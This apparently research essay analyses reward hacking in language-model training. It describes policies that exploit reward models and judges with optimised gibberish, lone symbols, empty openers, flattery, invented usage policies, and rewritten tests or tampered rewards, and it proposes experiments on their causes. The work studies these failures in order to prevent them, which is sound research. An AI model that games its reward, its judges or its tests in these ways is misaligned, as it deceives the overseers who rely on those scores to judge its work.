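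These studies are strong evidence that policies also find unreadable exploits. But there are far too few studies to estimate how often policies find each kind, and none used a reward model trained on human comparisons.

### Where the errors are

Whether most errors are in readable text depends on what "most" means. If every misjudged text counts equally, most errors are almost certainly in unreadable text. Suppose that 50 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would read naturally at each point in a text. A random string of 100 tokens would then read naturally about once in $10^{341}$ attempts. Even if reward models misjudged gibberish extremely rarely, they would still misjudge far more unreadable texts than readable ones.

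Random tokens, however, almost never outscored GPT-5's answers in the gibberish study, whereas the Llama-based reward model had a much higher error rate on the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2. This comparison is partly unfair, because a good answer is much easier to tell apart from random noise than from an answer with a subtle mistake.

Christian and colleagues had reward models score every possible one-token answer, so they didn't need to name a feature to test. One Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to ordinary words such as "wonder", "hope" and "bliss". This suggests that reward models don't generally overrate meaningless tokens, but the test can't detect errors on long gibberish.

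For training, the number of errors in a reward model matters less than whether a policy can reach them. The best token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found in their search of the Starling reward model scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the starting policy. That high score is an error, but the policy would write the sequence with a probability of only about $10^{-582}$, so in practice it would never reach it. Exploits found in training therefore can't show where a reward model makes most of its errors.

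### The case for concentration and the objections to it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, policies can learn only from text they produce. The argument that they mostly find readable exploits starts from this fact, and Lyu and colleagues' results show how much this restriction matters.

The argument also assumes that the starting policy almost always writes fluent text. This is reasonable for a model trained to follow instructions, but less certain for a base model. The assumption is also safer for long gibberish than for short symbols, because a policy needs only one unusual choice to write "{" and stop. Huang and colleagues' policy produced both, so a fluent starting policy makes unreadable exploits less likely but doesn't rule them out.

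For exploitation to concentrate in readable text, readable exploits must also be available to the policy. This is the best-supported part of the argument. Reward models overrate length, formatting, agreement and confidence, and ordinary answers already vary in all of these.

Finally, the argument assumes that a policy can't move from fluent text to high-scoring gibberish in small steps that each raise the reward. The evidence for this is thin. The low scores of shortened gibberish in the token-mapping experiment suggest that such a move is difficult. But the policy in that experiment also started from very low-scoring gibberish and steadily raised its score, so training can evidently find higher-scoring gibberish once a policy regularly writes it. The researchers didn't test text that was partly fluent and partly garbled, which an ordinary policy would have to produce along the way.

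KL penalties and fluent starting policies may be the only reasons that policies seem confined to readable exploits. This limits what those exploits can show about a reward model's errors, but both factors are still reasons to expect readable exploits in training. The evidence suggests that the starting policy matters more than the penalty. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs, and their Llama policy still wrote fluent invented rules in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. Huang and colleagues also used no penalty, but their policy ended up producing symbols and gibberish. A penalty might have prevented the long gibberish, but it would have done little against a lone symbol.

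The objection that auditors find only what they can name is a serious problem for conclusions based on audits. It applies less to these training runs, where the researchers first noticed suspicious rewards or shrinking answers and then read what the policy had written. They would have recognised gibberish as easily as an invented rule, and Huang and colleagues did recognise gibberish.

The evidence doesn't answer the objection about unpublished failures, because we can't tell from three training runs that were interesting enough to publish how often other runs end in gibberish. To answer it, researchers would need to do many runs without planted patterns, using a range of reward models and starting policies, and report every outcome, including the collapses.

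## Are non-semantic exploits a distinct category?

An exploit is classified as non-semantic by how its text looks to a person. A category is more useful if it also predicts something less visible. For example, bacterial and viral infections can both cause a sore throat, but doctors separate them because antibiotics cure only the bacterial ones. There are good practical reasons to treat long gibberish separately from flattery or padding, but no good evidence yet that the reward model scores it through a different mechanism.

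### Five criteria and five hard cases

One can sort exploits by what a reader sees, what in the reward model or judge causes the score, whether ordinary training reaches the exploit, which detectors catch it, and which remedies remove it. If non-semantic exploits were a distinct kind of failure, all five criteria should sort exploits into roughly the same groups. The table applies the criteria to five published cases. The causes it lists are mostly inferences, because few researchers have traced a high score to anything inside the reward model or judge.

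| Case | What a reader sees | Probable cause | Does ordinary training reach it? | What would catch it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | Nonsense | Unknown | Seldom | Any reader | A KL penalty discourages it; retraining is untested |
| Lone symbol accepted as an answer | A familiar character that answers nothing | The judge solves the problem itself | Yes, in at least one run | Any reader, or a length check | Retraining the judge |
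| Empty reasoning opener | Fluent words that answer nothing | The judge solves the problem itself | Yes | Any reader, or a length check | Retraining the judge |
| "Goblin" | A playful word | A reward for playful style | Yes | Word counts across many answers | Removing the reward and filtering the training data |
| Invented usage policy | A fluent refusal that cites a false rule | The judge accepts the rule as real | Yes | A human reader, but not the gold judge | Unknown; warnings in the judge's prompt failed |

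The lone symbol and the empty opener behave alike despite looking different. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge rejected both almost every time, but most of the improvement came from training on ordinary judging examples, so this is only modest evidence of a shared cause.

A single symbol and a long string of gibberish have little in common except that neither answers the question. A KL penalty greatly reduces the reward for the gibberish but hardly affects the symbol. The symbol also worked against judges that had a reference answer, while the gibberish worked against reward models that had none.

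Whether an exploit is readable also doesn't determine how easy it is to detect. Someone who reads one answer that mentions a goblin has no reason to suspect an exploit, so OpenAI had to count words across many answers to find it. The invented policy is about as obvious to a reader as gibberish, although it fooled the gold judge.

Whether training reaches an exploit depends as much on the policy as on the exploit's text. Huang and colleagues' base model learned to write long gibberish, which a fluent chat model would almost never sample, so the same text can be a danger in one training run and irrelevant in another. The exposure measure used by Lyu and colleagues treats a brace and a sentence the same way.

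*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures token-level artefacts (odd punctuation, repeated tokens, nonsense) separately from stylistic habits such as repeated openings. GPT-4o scored batches of policy responses from 0 to 1 for each. Artefacts were rare in the Llama policies, which mostly had formulaic openings and closings. The smallest Qwen policy began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", though many of those responses were truthful.

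The study then averages the two scores into one measure of reward hacking. A policy that scores 0 for artefacts and 0.8 for style gets 0.4, as does one with the scores reversed. A developer would want to know which it was, because a policy that writes nonsense is unusable, while one that says "Unfortunately" too often is only annoying.

### The case for a separate category

No labeler would prefer a page of gibberish to a good answer. When a reward model scores the gibberish higher, the labelers' preferences can't be the direct cause, so the error must come from how the network generalises. Flattery is different because labelers sometimes choose it themselves, and a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will reward it too.

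The distinction affects the remedy. A developer who hires more careful labelers may get a reward model that rewards flattery less, but has no reason to expect any change in how it scores gibberish. A program can easily generate training data against gibberish by pairing any jumble of tokens with any ordinary answer and marking the ordinary answer as better, without human judgement. It can't automatically mark agreement with the user as worse, because the user is often right.

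A fluent policy rarely samples gibberish, so the main risk from gibberish may come from outsiders who write text for a reward model to score. A security team would therefore have more reason to worry about it than a team that only trains chat models.

I think the argument about remedies is strong, but it separates exploits that labelers would endorse from exploits that they wouldn't, rather than readable text from unreadable text. Gibberish is the most obvious example of text labelers would reject, but they would also reject the invented usage policy and the heading with nothing after it, which are both in plain English. Some readable biases don't come from labelers either. The preference for "freedom" over "love" in Llama-based reward models seems to come from the base model.

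Labelers' biases could also raise the score of gibberish indirectly. If labelers tend to prefer answers that contain code, the reward model might learn an internal feature for code, and a jumble of programming terms might activate that feature far more strongly than any real answer does. Nobody would have chosen the jumble, but its score would still derive from a human preference. The examples in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* contain many programming terms, but this is weak evidence, since another Llama-based reward model gave single fragments of code some of its lowest scores.

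### The case against

The simplest argument against a separate category is that readable and unreadable exploits can both arise when a reward model scores text unlike its training data. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. A page of gibberish lies in such a region, and a 1,500-word answer to a simple question may too, which would make both cases of extremal Goodhart.

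This account explains some readable exploits much better than others. Flattery and occasional mentions of goblins occur in ordinary answers, so a reward model can overrate them even in text that resembles its training data. If distance from the training data is what matters, gibberish belongs in the same category as extreme padding, separate from flattery.

Many cases also fall between readable and unreadable text. The overoptimised Reddit summaries kept the gist of each post but ended in garbled pleas for help. One reward model favoured long answers with nonsense in the middle, and another gave high scores to wrong solutions followed by a string of logical connectives. Two careful people could easily disagree about which of these count as readable.

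But the cause could change suddenly even if the appearance changes gradually. Researchers could test for this by replacing more and more of a good answer with high-scoring gibberish and recording the score and the reward model's activations at each step. If both changed smoothly, that would favour a single mechanism. If the score collapsed at 20% gibberish and recovered only near 100%, with different activations before the collapse and after the recovery, that would favour separate mechanisms.

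One objection is that readable text may also score highly for reasons no reader can see. If so, readability tells us little about why an exploit works. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It attacked a small Llama-based reward model by editing answers that people had rejected. One attack replaced words only with alternatives that another language model rated as plausible in context. In 99.3% of cases, the edited answer outscored the preferred one, after about 49 edits on average. An attack that used the reward model's gradients to choose tokens, without requiring them to fit the context, needed about 94 edits.

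Readers of the edited answers wouldn't expect these particular words to raise the score so much. However, the test is only accurate if a rejected answer is still worse after dozens of edits. Some replacements may have removed a mistake or changed the answer's meaning, so the success rate probably overstates how often the reward model was wrong.

### Features that people cannot see

The idea that a network can rely on useful patterns invisible to people comes from research on images. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. For instance, the network might label an altered photo of a dog as a cat, even though the photo still looks like a dog to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples often exploit real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had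 regarded them as glitches.

They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \, f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set:

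$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y \, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average value of +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. The texture is useful, with $\rho = 0.2$. If an invisible change to the image can shift that value by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.3, so the texture isn't robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy whether or not a person could see the pattern, so a network will use the texture along with ears and tails.

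Their main experiment tested whether such features carry real information. They altered every training image slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, following a fixed rule, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every new label was wrong. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 43.7% correctly on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would get about 10% right, and 64.4% on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes than usual. Relying on the visible features would have led to wrong answers, so the network must have learned from patterns that people couldn't see.

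This could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned best from the mislabelled images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that glitches also exist. He altered images to fool one network but not ten others. These images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images made by the standard method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, a network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard method, having learned the false labels but nothing useful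 about the real classes.

Nakkiran also built a case with no invisible features, in which the task was to tell black images from white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand very large changes to the pixels, but tiny changes could fool a network that had trained until it memorised the wrong labels. Human comparisons are much noisier, so a reward model that memorises its training data might well develop similar faults.

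In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that both kinds exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and real features.

Later work complicates this picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible features that are only artefacts of a dataset from those that look meaningless but are entangled with visible, meaningful ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for a stricter test, in which a feature counts as useful only if it stays useful when networks learn in quite different ways. The limits of what people can see are also uncertain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper,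 cites an experiment in which altered images fooled people who had only a short time to look.

By this argument, ordinary answers may contain statistical patterns that predict human choices but that no reader would notice, such as a certain mix of connecting words. A reward model that uses these patterns would be more accurate on ordinary answers, but it would also overrate any text with a high concentration of them, whether gibberish or a fluent essay. A readable exploit might then get some of its score from the same patterns that raise the score of gibberish.

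The analogy to altered photos fits fluent text with a few changed words much better than it fits gibberish. The photos still looked normal, whereas a page of gibberish isn't a slight alteration of any normal text. So this research makes it plausible that readable answers earn points for reasons readers can't see, but it helps much less to explain why gibberish scores well.

### How published classifications divide exploits

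*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* includes a table that sorts attacks by whether their text is readable or "non-linguistic" and by whether researchers found them by hand, with gradients or with reinforcement learning. The paper's own attack is the only one listed that combines reinforcement learning with non-linguistic text. The table fairly shows what was new about this attack, but it handles short answers poorly.

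The paper classifies Zhao and colleagues' attacks as readable, although they include a lone colon. In its discussion of earlier work, it groups Huang and colleagues' attacks, which include a lone brace, with non-linguistic attacks. Yet a colon is as easy to read as a brace and just as useless as an answer. The term "readable" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person recognises the characters or that the text's meaning could explain the score, and a lone symbol is readable only in the first sense.

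Wang and colleagues' survey, from April 2026, ignores readability and sorts exploits by where they occur. It has four levels:

| Level | What the policy exploits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that correlate with reward | Wordiness, flattery, formatting |
| Representation | Shortcuts that look like real work | Invented reasoning, memorised patterns |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the reward model or judge | Blind spots, manipulation of the judge |
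| Environment | The tests, tools and logs around the task | Rewritten tests, tampered rewards |

"Goblin" clearly belongs at the feature level, and the invented usage policy at the evaluator level. An empty opener could belong at the representation level, because it imitates the start of a solution, or at the evaluator level, because it exploits a blind spot.

The survey has no separate class for meaningless text. Gibberish fits the evaluator level best, since it exploits a blind spot in the reward model. But the survey describes that level as one where the policy comes to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate, and a policy can find gibberish just by repeating whatever scored well. The repeated fragments could also be called a surface trait and put at the feature level. The levels are meant to escalate as policies become more capable, and gibberish has no obvious place on that scale.

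The survey traces all four levels to compression. A reward reduces the many dimensions of human values to one, so very different answers can get the same score. This explains why an invented proof might tie with a real one, but it doesn't by itself explain why gibberish beats a good answer by 26 points. Explaining that also requires the survey's second factor, optimisation strong enough to reach text where the reward model extrapolates badly.

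The survey's scheme is more useful for deciding what to repair, while the readability table is more useful for judging whether a human reviewer would notice an exploit. Neither was designed to test whether meaningless text has its own cause.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most direct test would compare what happens inside a reward model when it scores each kind of exploit. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on a reward model's activations and picks out features whose activity differs between reward hacking and normal reasoning steps. Researchers could do the same for padding, flattery and gibberish, then switch off the features behind one and see whether the others lose their advantage. If switching off the features behind padding cut gibberish's lead from 26 points to 5, that would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism. If the lead fell only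 to 25, padding and gibberish would probably have separate causes.

However, a feature can become active without its usual cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that many adversarial examples work this way. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap slightly. If 40 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.25, the target feature receives an activation of 0.5 even though nothing in the input resembles what that feature represents. Gibberish made of many unrelated fragments might activate a feature for clear explanation in this way. Good answers would activate the same feature by a different route, and simply counting shared features would not reveal the difference.

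The evidence comes from toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, and from an image classifier. In the toy networks, more overlap between features made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. Nobody seems to have tested this in a reward model.

Testing whether gibberish transfers between reward models would also help identify its cause. If gibberish found with one reward model also scored highly on models with different base models but the same comparisons, the cause would probably lie in the comparisons. If it transferred only between reward models built on the same base model, the cause would more likely be inherited from that model. If it didn't transfer at all, it would look like one of Nakkiran's bugs. There seems to be no published test of this. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* attacked a Llama-based and a Qwen-based reward model with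 separately trained policies and found different patterns for each. But it also found different patterns for a single reward model when it changed the token mapping, so we can't infer from the difference whether either kind of gibberish would transfer.

Such a test would need readable exploits for comparison. Christian and colleagues found that similar reward models disagree a good deal even about ordinary words, so imperfect transfer wouldn't by itself show that gibberish exploits are a distinct category.

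Researchers could also repeat the relabelling experiment with text. They would take pairs of gibberish strings, label as better whichever string an existing reward model scores higher, and train a new reward model only on these pairs. If the new model predicted human choices between ordinary answers better than chance, the gibberish would have to contain patterns that matter for the quality of ordinary answers. The new model should start from a different base model, so that a shared base can't explain the result.

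The last test is whether training against one kind of exploit protects against the other. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models against several attacks and tested each model against all of them. They used 100 prompts with three rejected answers each and allowed up to 512 edits per answer. The sentence attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer and succeeded if the score rose at all. The table counts a failed attack as 512 edits.

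| Reward model trained against | Gradient-guided token swaps: success | Gradient-guided token swaps: average edits | Inserted sentences: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | 94 | 2.33% |
| Token swaps | 68.3% | 258 | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0% | 142 | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 64.7% | 272 | 0.03% |

After training against inserted sentences, a token-swap attack needed 48 more edits, about 30% of the increase from training directly against token swaps. Training against token swaps achieved only about 13% of the possible reduction in successful sentence attacks. Protection therefore carries over partly, and apparently more from readable attacks to token swaps than the reverse. For rerankers, which order search results, training against inserted sentences made token swaps slightly easier, so the result may not generalize.

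This is the closest existing test, but only a loose one. The inserted sentences were random facts, not flattery or padding. The token swaps changed a readable answer piece by piece, so they may not have produced anything like the long gibberish. The sentence attack also rarely worked in the first place, which left little room for improvement.

Beigi and colleagues used Bukharin and colleagues' method as a baseline. The method retrains a reward model on bad answers that reward models score differently. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the retrained model gave in to users' objections 47.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% after ordinary training and 53.8% with a KL penalty. Retraining on these answers may therefore offer some protection against flattery, although they include readable answers as well as garbled ones. Beigi and colleagues think the method didn't help more because the reward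 models share biases from their training data and so score flattery similarly.

A cleaner experiment would be to retrain one copy of a reward model only on token-mapped gibberish and another only on padding and flattery, then attack both copies with every kind of exploit and train policies against each copy.
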